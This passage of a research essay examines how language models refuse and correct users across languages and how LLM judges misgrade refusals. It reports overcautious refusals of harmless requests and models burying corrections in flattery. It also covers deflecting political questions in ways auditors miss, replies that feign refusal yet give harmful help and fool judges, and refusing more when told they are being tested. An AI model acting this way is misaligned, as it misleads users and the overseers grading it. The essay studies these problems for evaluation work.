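Censorship explains the clustering better. Companies in China must register a generative AI service with the internet regulator before launching it publicly. By November 2025, 611 services had registered, according to *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*, a briefing by the think tank CEIAS. For *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked models from China and elsewhere 145 political questions. The Chinese models refused far more often, and their answers were shorter and less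 accurate. The differences were smaller for less sensitive questions, so Pan and Xu conclude that technology and markets can't fully explain them.

*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), which tested models on the status of Taiwan, distinguishes "hard" censorship, where the model refuses completely, from "soft" censorship, where it evades or deflects. On this reading, the Chinese-developed models used the hard kind more in English and the soft kind more in Chinese. The forbidden topics are the same in both languages, so they don't explain the switch. Developers may have worked hardest on the replies that Chinese citizens will read. Liu and colleagues note that a deflection is harder for an auditor to spot than a refusal and plausibly has fewer drawbacks for the developer, but they have no direct evidence of what the companies intended.

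The third possible explanation is training data. A model learns to write Chinese from Chinese text, some of it from state media and perhaps full of stock phrases about proper channels. Even American models, whose makers don't answer to Beijing, change with the language. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, reports research in which GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers friendlier to Beijing in Chinese than in English. This finding concerns the models' political answers and doesn't show that they refuse differently.

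Liu and colleagues consider regulation, training data and spillover from ordinary safety training as reasons why the models restrict so much political material, but say that their experiments can't separate them. Two further tests could help. One is to run the Chinese version of these requests on American models, since the study ran it only on Chinese-developed ones. The other is to ask the Chinese-developed models, in Chinese, for something unpolitical that they ought to refuse, such as the forged medical certificate. If they deflected that request too, politeness or training data would become a more likely explanation, while an outright refusal would strengthen the case for censorship.

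Politeness probably contributes least of the three, though it may affect the phrasing. The cause makes little difference to the person with the petition, who doesn't find out in any case. It matters more to anyone who wants models to follow local norms, because a developer could pass off a censored answer as Chinese courtesy.

### Correcting users in five languages

*Pushback in a Haystack*, the widest comparison of directness across languages, examines whether and how models correct false beliefs, not how they refuse requests. Users asked for something harmless and mentioned a false belief in passing. For example, a student might ask for search terms to help with an astronomy exam and mention that, according to a textbook, sunspots increase every hundred years. The model could supply the search terms with or without pointing out that the cycle takes about eleven years.

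They tested seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in English, German, Chinese, Hindi and Yoruba, with 537 false statements in each language. Another model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, then marked four kinds of phrase in the replies:

- Explicit correction, such as "is false".
- Indirect correction, such as "is increasingly viewed as an oversimplification".
- Praise, such as "excellent and insightful".
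- Confirmation, such as "validates your finding".

The models objected to the false statement in 65% of their replies. When they objected in Hindi, Chinese or Yoruba, most of the replies corrected it only indirectly. Many of the objections in English and German also lacked an explicit correction. In 29% of all replies, the model mixed objection with approval, usually putting the approval first.

Ten native speakers, two for each language, checked the labelling. In every language, including English, Gemini 3.5 Flash had more trouble recognising the softer phrases of indirect correction than explicit correction. Its agreement with the speakers (kappa) ranged from 0.55 to 0.69 for indirect correction and from 0.75 to 0.86 for explicit correction.

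The idea of high-context cultures would fit this pattern, but the models' use of praise is evidence against that explanation. Five of the seven models praised users most in Hindi, whereas research on people has found that compliments are common in American English and more restrained in South and East Asia. If the models had learned politeness from Hindi speakers, they should have praised users less in Hindi.

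Most of the models whose reasoning the researchers could read reasoned almost entirely in English, whatever language the user had chosen. The Hindi reply may therefore reflect an English draft as much as Hindi norms of politeness.

Weaker skill in a language could also make a model indirect. If it is uncertain what a Yoruba sentence about organic chemistry means, it has good reason to hedge. The researchers partly allowed for this by also asking the models directly whether each statement was true. The models objected less often when the same statement came up in passing than when asked about it directly, so ignorance doesn't explain all of their silence. But a model that can identify a statement as false may still lack the Yoruba to contradict a professor politely.

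### What readers noticed

The same researchers tested whether people took in the corrections. They recruited 100 speakers each of English, German and Chinese through Prolific and assigned each person to one kind of reply: explicit correction, indirect correction, approval followed by indirect correction, or approval alone. Each participant read five replies about five false statements and rated each statement's accuracy on a five-point scale before and after reading. To disguise the study's purpose, the researchers asked participants to pick out the best search terms.

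Only explicit correction reliably moved the English and German speakers towards the truth, and many of them still missed the correction or weren't persuaded by it. The table shows how often participants rated the false statement as somewhat or very inaccurate after reading the reply.

| Kind of reply | English speakers | German speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect correction | 28.7% | 28.6% |
| Explicit correction | 46.7% | 43.8% |

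Objections are easy to overlook. The models' replies averaged about 47 lines, and the objection took up two or three of those lines. In this experiment, the objection came in the first fifth of the reply, so users may miss it more often in ordinary replies, where it can come anywhere.

The Chinese speakers' ratings, by contrast, shifted significantly only after approval followed by indirect correction, and explicit correction had no reliable effect. If this result holds up, the same softness that made English readers miss the message would have helped Chinese readers accept it. A Chinese reader may know from experience that "this is basically true, but" introduces a correction, much as Blum-Kulka's participants recognised "Can you open the window?" as a request.

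Several more ordinary explanations are possible. Each group had only about 25 people for each of the four kinds of reply. The Chinese speakers judged different statements from the other groups, and those statements may have been harder to correct. The Chinese speakers were also better educated on average and read the instructions in English, so it would be odd if they didn't understand a sentence that calls a claim incorrect. The ratings measured belief rather than comprehension, so they may have understood the sentence without believing it.

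The researchers left Hindi and Yoruba, where the models were most indirect, out of this part of the research because the models didn't consistently write natural-sounding replies in either language. Nobody yet knows what readers miss in these two languages, though they probably miss more than readers of the other languages do.

### The clarity cost of indirectness

The loss can be expressed as a simple difference:

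clarity cost = share who get the message from the direct version − share who get it from the indirect version

For the corrections, this comes to 18 percentage points in English (46.7 − 28.7) and 15 in German (43.8 − 28.6). With so few people per version, the three-point difference between the languages is not meaningful. The replies were also real model output, so the direct and indirect versions differed in more than their directness.

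Misunderstanding a refusal should often do less harm than misunderstanding a correction. Someone who asks for a forged medical certificate and doesn't get one can see that they don't have it, though they may waste ten minutes trying again. They also only have to notice the refusal, whereas a student who reads that a textbook is wrong has to decide which source to trust.

The corrections are a much better guide to partial answers. In the summary of the medicine leaflet, the user gets most of what they asked for, and the only hint that the dose is missing is the remark about a pharmacist. A user who skims past that remark may not notice the omission. Safe completions, which OpenAI now prefers to bare refusals, and the hedged political answers in Chinese have the same structure. Users depend more on a chatbot to say plainly what it has left out when it gives them more help.

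This also weakens the case for softening refusals by burying them. *Pushback in a Haystack* cites research on feedback at work and in education suggesting that criticism sandwiched between compliments may not work well. Guidance for textbook writers recommends direct cues such as "This is incorrect" for common misconceptions. But none of this rules out a sympathetic sentence before an outright refusal.

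The researchers considered testing replies that combined approval with explicit correction, but the models produced too few of them. Such replies would have been the closest thing to a refusal whose content stays the same across cultures while its courtesies vary. Someone would have to write them by hand to find out whether the courtesies make the refusal less clear.

### Differences that nobody seems to have chosen

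The models in these studies didn't have a single refusal style, although people who argue about one sometimes assume it already exists and debate whether to keep it. The models became vaguer in Chinese when the subject was politics and more effusive in Hindi when the user was wrong. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* reports that testers saw Korean refusals that weren't worded as direct denials.

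Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic calls for these differences in its published rules. Censorship may be an exception, since a Chinese developer could have chosen to make its model deflect, but no company has said it did. The other differences seem to result from uneven training data, safety training done largely in English, and the models' varying command of each language.

A developer who wanted one clear refusal style would have to train and test it in each language, because a model's refusals in English are a poor guide to its refusals in Somali. Following local norms would take just as much work. A model's current habits in Hindi are not evidence of how Hindi speakers like to be refused or corrected, so leaving those habits alone isn't a form of cultural respect.

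A model's indirectness in a given language seems to be adjustable. When the researchers made models begin each reply with "Wait a minute", in English or in the user's language, the models corrected more false statements, often with less padding. They also objected to some true statements, and a change this crude can't produce good manners.

How far a model should adjust its refusals depends on how much clarity is lost, which may well vary between languages and between native and second-language readers. The only figures so far are for English and German, and they come from corrections, not refusals.

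## How graders misjudge indirect and direct refusals

A developer who wants to change how a model refuses in Farsi needs a grader that can recognise a refusal in Farsi. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the most detailed evidence on how LLM judges perform outside English. It describes a project by AI safety institutes and other public bodies from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. The same testers noticed that models often explain before they refuse in Farsi.

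### One judge for ten languages

The testers sent requests to two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The requests included how a user could download pirated software without detection and how people escape the consequences of tax fraud. The testers used a third model, which they don't name, to judge the replies, and speakers of each language then checked its verdicts. Both the model and the human reviewers judged whether each reply was acceptable, meaning safe and relevant, and whether it was a refusal.

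Under the written criteria, a reply counted as a refusal only if it refused outright, for example with "sorry I cannot help with that", and did not comply anywhere. It could still include reasons and legal alternatives. The testing ended around February 2025, so the results may not apply to current judges.

The judge and the humans disagreed on more than 5% of labels in six of the ten languages: Japanese (18.9%), Telugu (15.0%), Mandarin (10.6%), Farsi (8.9%), French (8.3%) and Korean (6.7%). These figures combine several tests, some of which had nothing to do with refusing, so they aren't error rates for refusals.

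In Farsi, the judge detected a refusal only if it came at the start of the reply. It often missed even an explicit "I can't" in the middle. A judge with this weakness could still do well in English, where Li and colleagues found that models rarely explain before they refuse.

Some misjudgments may have a technical cause. *AfriGuard* (2026) measured refusals in ten African languages with two detectors, and its own detector found more refusals than the standard one. The paper suggests this may be partly because its detector could read more of the text before a length limit cut it off. A detector that reads only the first part of a reply will miss a late refusal in any language.

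### What the judge missed in Japanese

The Japanese team published full counts for 400 prompts per model.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Replies that people called refusals | 152 | 224 |
| How many of these the judge recognised | 67 (44%) | 150 (67%) |
| Replies that only the judge called refusals | 0 | 0 |
| Refusal rate according to people | 38% | 56% |
| Refusal rate according to the judge | 17% | 38% |

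The judge never mistook another kind of reply for a refusal, but it missed more than half of Model 1's refusals and a third of Model 2's. Its labels still matched people's roughly 80% of the time, because so many replies weren't refusals. The misses also exaggerated the difference between the models. Model 2 refused about one and a half times as often as Model 1 by people's labels, but more than twice as often by the judge's.

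The annotators could see the judge's verdict and which model had written the reply. Some may have deferred to the judge, in which case a blind check would have found more errors.

Part of the disagreement may come from different definitions, because the judge's instructions were to look for outright refusals and the annotators may have counted indirect ones too. The Japanese team doesn't sort the missed refusals by wording, so its results don't show how many were indirect. But different definitions can't explain why the judge missed explicit refusals in Farsi, or why it labelled a Kiswahili reply that began "Samahani, siwezi" ("Sorry, I can't") as "no refusal". Overall disagreement in Kiswahili was 5% or less, and the Kenyan team found that the judge counted more replies there as refusals than people did.

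### Whether four languages avoid saying no

The exercise's detailed findings give little support to the claim in its summary that speakers of French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi avoid direct rejections because they find them impolite. That claim would have explained why the judge struggled in those languages.

The French team's main example of a refusal opens with "Je ne peux pas te donner de conseils juridiques" ("I can't give you legal advice"), which is as direct as any English refusal. The team reports that refusals always came with a justification and that some were a warning followed by harmless general information, but it doesn't report that French speakers dislike a plain no.

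The Korean team says that some refusals weren't direct denials. In its example, a user asks whether it seems unfair that only big companies benefit from trademark protection. The English reply corrects the user's misconceptions, while the Korean one suggests more support for small creators. Both replies answer the question, so the example shows a difference in emphasis rather than an indirect refusal.

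The Japanese team doesn't discuss the politeness of refusals. It reports that 62% of outputs in the 400-prompt test were in English, although the prompts were in Japanese. Some of the refusals the judge missed were therefore probably in English, and indirect Japanese phrasing can't explain why it missed those.

The best evidence is for Farsi, but it comes from a single evaluator, who offered politeness only as a possible explanation. One of the models answered Farsi prompts in English 35% of the time. The evaluator also describes replies that avoided the request altogether. When asked in Farsi about creating malware, a model gave general information about software development and never mentioned malware, whereas its English reply called malware unethical. The model may have misunderstood the Farsi question.

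Outright refusals were also rare in Telugu, which isn't on the list of supposedly polite languages, but more than 75% of one model's replies to Telugu prompts were in English. The testers found indirect refusals in replies to Cantonese prompts too, but those replies were seldom wholly in Cantonese. The two models seem to have refused less directly when the prompt wasn't in English, but because their replies were often in the wrong language, they are weak evidence of local norms of politeness.

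### Warnings that fool the judge

The judge also made the opposite mistake and accepted replies that sounded cautious but gave harmful help. This was the most common reason for disagreement across the exercise. In Malay, models sometimes said they couldn't help and then immediately helped. For a Telugu prompt about faking an advertisement with a brand's spokesperson, one model listed the steps and added a short section on ethics. The judge accepted the reply because of that section.

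In the Japanese test, the judge accepted 40 of the 81 Model 1 replies that people found unacceptable, and 19 of the 30 such replies from Model 2. The Japanese team considers the judge promising for screening because it never rejected a reply that people accepted. But screening is mainly meant to catch bad replies, and the judge accepted more than half of them.

The judge seems to have relied too much on a reply's tone and the position of its warnings. A model could exploit this by opening with a firm refusal and then complying, while a tactful model that explained before refusing might get no credit for the refusal.

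### Newer judges and wider definitions

A judge can do much better when its instructions cover indirect refusals. In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026) told their judge to count as a refusal any reply that gave no substantive help or offered a safe alternative. Native speakers checked 320 of its labels in each of five Indian languages. Agreement (kappa) was 0.85 to 0.91 in Hindi, Bengali, Tamil and Kannada, but only 0.56 in Telugu. Four prompts accounted for 46 of the 68 disagreements in Telugu, so the judge may have had trouble with a few requests rather than with the language as a whole.

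Garg and colleagues used both a newer judge and a wider definition, so it isn't clear which helped more. The wider definition also puts "I can't write that", a polite hint and a deflection in the same category. This works for counting how often a model withholds help, but it doesn't show whether users would know they had been refused.

The narrowest definitions of refusal, by contrast, can miss indirect ones. *HealMed* (2026), a test of medical questions in nine languages, counted a failure only when a model explicitly declined and gave no substantive information. By this measure, GPT-4o failed to answer 0.44% of questions overall and 2% in Zulu. If a model responded to a question in Zulu by vaguely recommending a clinic, the reply wouldn't count as a failure, so the test could miss replies that leave a patient unsure whether they got an answer.

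A judge's high overall agreement with humans is reassuring only if it also holds for indirect refusals. In *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026), three judges typically matched human annotators more than 85% of the time on whether a model had complied or refused, though they did worse in Igbo. Human reviewers accepted over 87% of the labels from *AfriGuard*'s judge. The Japanese judge's 80% isn't far below these figures, yet that judge missed a large share of refusals.

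Agreement between judges is even less informative, because judges that all ignored the middle of a reply would also agree with each other. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) found almost perfect agreement about refusals among three judges, with a kappa of about 0.98, but didn't compare them with human experts.

### Thirty-one blunt remarks and fourteen hints

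In *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied how AI agents talk while playing Werewolf, a game in which players try to work out who is secretly a werewolf. They tested a judge that sorted remarks by Brown and Levinson's politeness strategies, from blunt ("bald on-record") to hinting ("off-record").

The researchers tested the judge on 135 remarks from an earlier study in which people gave feedback on things such as a recital. It recognised all 31 blunt remarks but only one of the 14 hints. They discount this gap because the people who labelled the remarks knew what each speaker really thought. "It was interesting" is a hint if the speaker privately rated the performance 0 out of 3, but a judge without that rating can reasonably take it at face value. The judge matched the researchers' labels 91% of the time on 43 remarks from the game for which two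 researchers had agreed on the strategy.

This is a fair defence, although remarks that two people label identically are probably the easier ones. A judge of refusals should also have an advantage, because it can check whether the reply gives the help requested. But the person who asked how the recital went doesn't know the private rating either. When a judge misses a hint, the hint may be too obscure, and a developer would need native readers to find out whether it is.

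The same researchers had a model rewrite 13 remarks from the game as hints. Only one rewrite kept its meaning according to both human checkers. In another, an accusation that a player looked like a wolf protecting a partner became an offer to let everyone else decide what the pattern meant. The checkers often disagreed, so the exact figure is uncertain. Still, a developer who asks a model to make its Japanese refusals more indirect could easily end up with replies that no longer refuse.

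### Judges that prefer English and judges that mark it down

Judges can also favour one language over another, and two studies seem to disagree about which. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, gave seven judges multiple-choice questions with a right answer in one language and a wrong answer in another. Most judges favoured the English answer, whether or not it was correct, despite instructions to ignore language. When the question was not in English, some judges still preferred the English answer, while others favoured the one in the language of the question.

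Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, tested four language models that gave marks out of 5 and four reward models, which are trained to produce a score directly. Each judge scored one reply at a time. The questions and replies were professional translations of the same text in 23 languages, so the scores should have been equal across languages. The table shows average scores for some of the languages. The reward-model scores are standardised, so only the differences between them matter.

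| Language | Judges, all questions | Judges, safety questions | Reward models, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 3.71 | 2.91 | 0.22 |
| Persian | 3.50 | 2.80 | 0.17 |
| Korean | 3.46 | 2.77 | 0.07 |
| Japanese | 3.46 | 2.70 | −0.14 |
| Hebrew | 3.44 | 2.54 | 0.29 |
| English | 3.25 | 2.59 | −0.54 |
| French | 3.23 | 2.62 | −0.30 |

Hindi consistently scored well and English poorly. Hebrew also scored higher than English overall, though not with the judges on safety questions. The researchers found that judges tended to score more generously when they were less certain about the text, but this didn't explain the whole difference. *Fairness or Fluency?* cites earlier studies in which judges gave less common languages lower scores, so the direction of the bias may depend on the judges and the material.

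The two results can both be true, because choosing between an English answer and a Hindi one is a different task from scoring a Hindi answer alone. They also have different consequences for refusals. Suppose a judge adds a fixed bonus to everything in a language:

score = quality of the reply + bonus for the language

When a developer compares two Hindi refusals, both get the bonus, so it wouldn't push the model towards a blunter or softer style. The bonus matters when every language has the same pass mark. With one such pass mark, a reward model accepted 23% of English replies to safety questions and 67% of their Ukrainian translations. A cold or evasive refusal might pass in Hindi and fail in English, and the developer would conclude that the Hindi refusals were fine.

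A judge's preference for English matters when a model sometimes answers in the wrong language, as the models in the joint exercise did. If a model writes one refusal in Korean and one in English for a Korean user, the judge could reward the English one, which the user may not be able to read.

Neither study tested refusal styles. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* reports scores for the worse of two replies to each question, so it doesn't show how a judge would score a good refusal. After the researchers removed each language's average, 18.8% of the remaining variation came from particular items scoring higher in some languages than in others. A preference for direct refusals in one language and indirect ones in another would add to this variation, but so would many other things.

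### The people who check the judges

All these comparisons treat human labels as the correct answer, but some of those labels came from only one person.

| What they checked | Who did it | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Farsi replies in the joint exercise | One evaluator for Canada's institute | No second check |
| Cantonese replies | One annotator for Canada's institute | Applied the law and culture of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada |
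| Telugu replies | One native speaker for Canada's institute | No second check |
| Japanese replies | Annotators for Japan's institute | Could see the judge's verdict |
| Korean replies | Four reviewers for South Korea's institute | Sometimes disagreed strongly |
| Five Indian languages in Garg and colleagues' study | One native speaker per language, from among the authors and their colleagues | Could see the judge's label |

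The Farsi evaluator recommends cross-checks that include speakers from Afghanistan and Tajikistan. The evaluator also notes that the prompts were in formal Farsi, while people may chat with a model informally.

The Korean labels weren't stable even with four reviewers, because reviewers sometimes changed their minds on a second reading. Sometimes the judge's verdict helped a reviewer reconsider. Human graders can also differ in strictness from one language to another. The French and English annotators saw similar replies about disabling copyright protection, but only the French annotator considered the reply detailed enough to act on.

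Instructions also cause differences in grading. The Mandarin team marked a reply as "not a refusal" if it called the activity illegal and suggested legal methods but never declined outright. The Farsi and Cantonese teams described similar replies as implicit refusals. The Korean team answered "yes" if a reply met most of its criteria. The exercise's refusal rates therefore don't measure quite the same thing in each language.

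People who rate replies for developers have more influence, because training can copy their preferences. OpenAI's annotators favoured an American hotline number, which shows how a local assumption can enter the training data. Anyone assessing a rubric for Korean refusals would want to know where the raters live, what language they grew up speaking and what instructions they received.

### How a missed refusal changes the style

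Suppose a model refuses harmful requests in Farsi in two ways (the numbers here are invented). In 20% of refusals it opens with "I can't", and in the other 80% it gives a reason first and declines later. Both kinds are safe and clear to Farsi speakers. The rubric gives one point for a refusal, and the judge recognises every direct refusal but only half of the indirect ones.

Out of 100 refusals, the 20 direct ones earn 20 points and the 80 reason-first ones earn 40. Suppose that training makes each style as common in the next round as its share of the points. Direct refusals earned 20 of the 60 points, so they rise to 33%. In general,

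new ratio of direct to reason-first = old ratio × (detection rate for direct ÷ detection rate for reason-first)

Here the detection rates are 1 and 0.5, so the ratio doubles every round.

| Round | Direct refusals | Reason-first refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 20% | 80% |
| 1 | 33% | 67% |
| 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 67% | 33% |
| 4 | 80% | 20% |
| 5 | 89% | 11% |

Nobody chose direct refusals, and the rubric doesn't mention them. A smaller error would have the same effect more slowly. If the judge recognised 90% of reason-first refusals, direct ones would become the majority after 14 rounds. Real training is more complicated, and developers often limit how far a model can move from its starting behaviour, so the change could be slower or stop early. None of the studies described here tested this by training a model on such scores.

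The same error has the opposite effect on harmless requests, where the rubric would normally give a point for helping and none for refusing. A direct refusal earns nothing, but the grader mistakes half of the reason-first refusals for help and gives them the point. Training would therefore take longer to remove needless refusals if they were indirect. A model trained on both harmful and harmless requests could learn to refuse the harmful ones bluntly and evade the harmless ones.

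### Better graders

The most obvious remedy is to have native speakers check the judge, but they have to check direct and indirect refusals separately. For each language, a developer could collect 100 refusals of each kind and have several native speakers label them without seeing the judge's verdicts. If the judge recognised half of the indirect refusals, the margin of error would be about 10 percentage points, which is small enough to reveal a problem as large as the Japanese one.

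The developer should also record where the raters disagree. If three of five Korean readers think a reply is a refusal and two don't, a single "correct" label would hide that the reply is unclear.

The Farsi evaluator recommends guidelines for each language, particularly for identifying refusals. These could include an instruction to read the whole reply and a list of phrases that speakers commonly use to decline. But they could also write a stereotype into the rubric. A developer who trusted the summary of the joint exercise would write French guidelines that lead graders to expect indirect refusals, although the French team's own example begins with "I can't". It would be safer to use one definition of a refusal for every language and vary only the examples, which should come from real replies that native speakers have read.

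Vij and colleagues also suggest testing judges with different instructions and in different languages, and having people review borderline cases. A developer could go further and require the judge to quote the sentence that declines the request, wherever it appears. If the judge couldn't find one, a person could check whether the refusal was just indirect or whether the user would miss it too.

Adjusting the scores afterwards is easier but fixes less. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, a separate correction for each language reduced the differences in acceptance rates by 60.9% on average. But shifting every Farsi score by the same amount doesn't change which Farsi refusal scores highest, so it wouldn't correct the bias in the worked example.

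Test conditions also affect how often models refuse. When Garg and colleagues told models they were in a safety test, refusals of harmful requests rose by 13.8 percentage points on average, and refusals of harmless requests in the Indian languages rose from 6.9% to 11.3%. Graders who see only obvious tests may therefore be judging refusals that ordinary users rarely get.

The most useful change would probably be to score clarity and courtesy separately. For clarity, the grader would say whether the user will get what they asked for and whether the reply makes that plain. For courtesy, the grader would rate how the reply comes across. A single score for "refusal quality" can't distinguish a clear but rude refusal from a kind one that nobody understands, and they need different fixes. A developer could also multiply the two scores, so that warmth can't make up for a refusal that readers miss.

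Language models may be better suited to the first score than the second. In *Human-LLM Alignment in Language Attitudes Toward Non-Native Japanese*, Orita, Ogawa and Kawahara (2026) asked 1,536 native speakers of Japanese to rate the writers of e-mails, some of which declined a request. Learners of Japanese wrote half of the e-mails, and the other half were native speakers' rewrites of the same messages. On a five-point scale, people rated the learners lower than the native speakers by 1.11 points for fluency, 0.57 for competence and 0.49 for warmth.

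Six language models also rated the native versions of the same e-mails higher, but all six underestimated the difference in warmth. The closest estimate was 0.38. The results combine refusals with requests, and the learners' e-mails probably contained mistakes that a chatbot wouldn't make. Even so, a model that underestimates how cold a foreign-sounding e-mail seems to Japanese readers could also underestimate how cold a chatbot's refusal seems. A developer might rely on such a model to identify refusals once native speakers have checked its judgments, but should keep asking people how the refusals feel.
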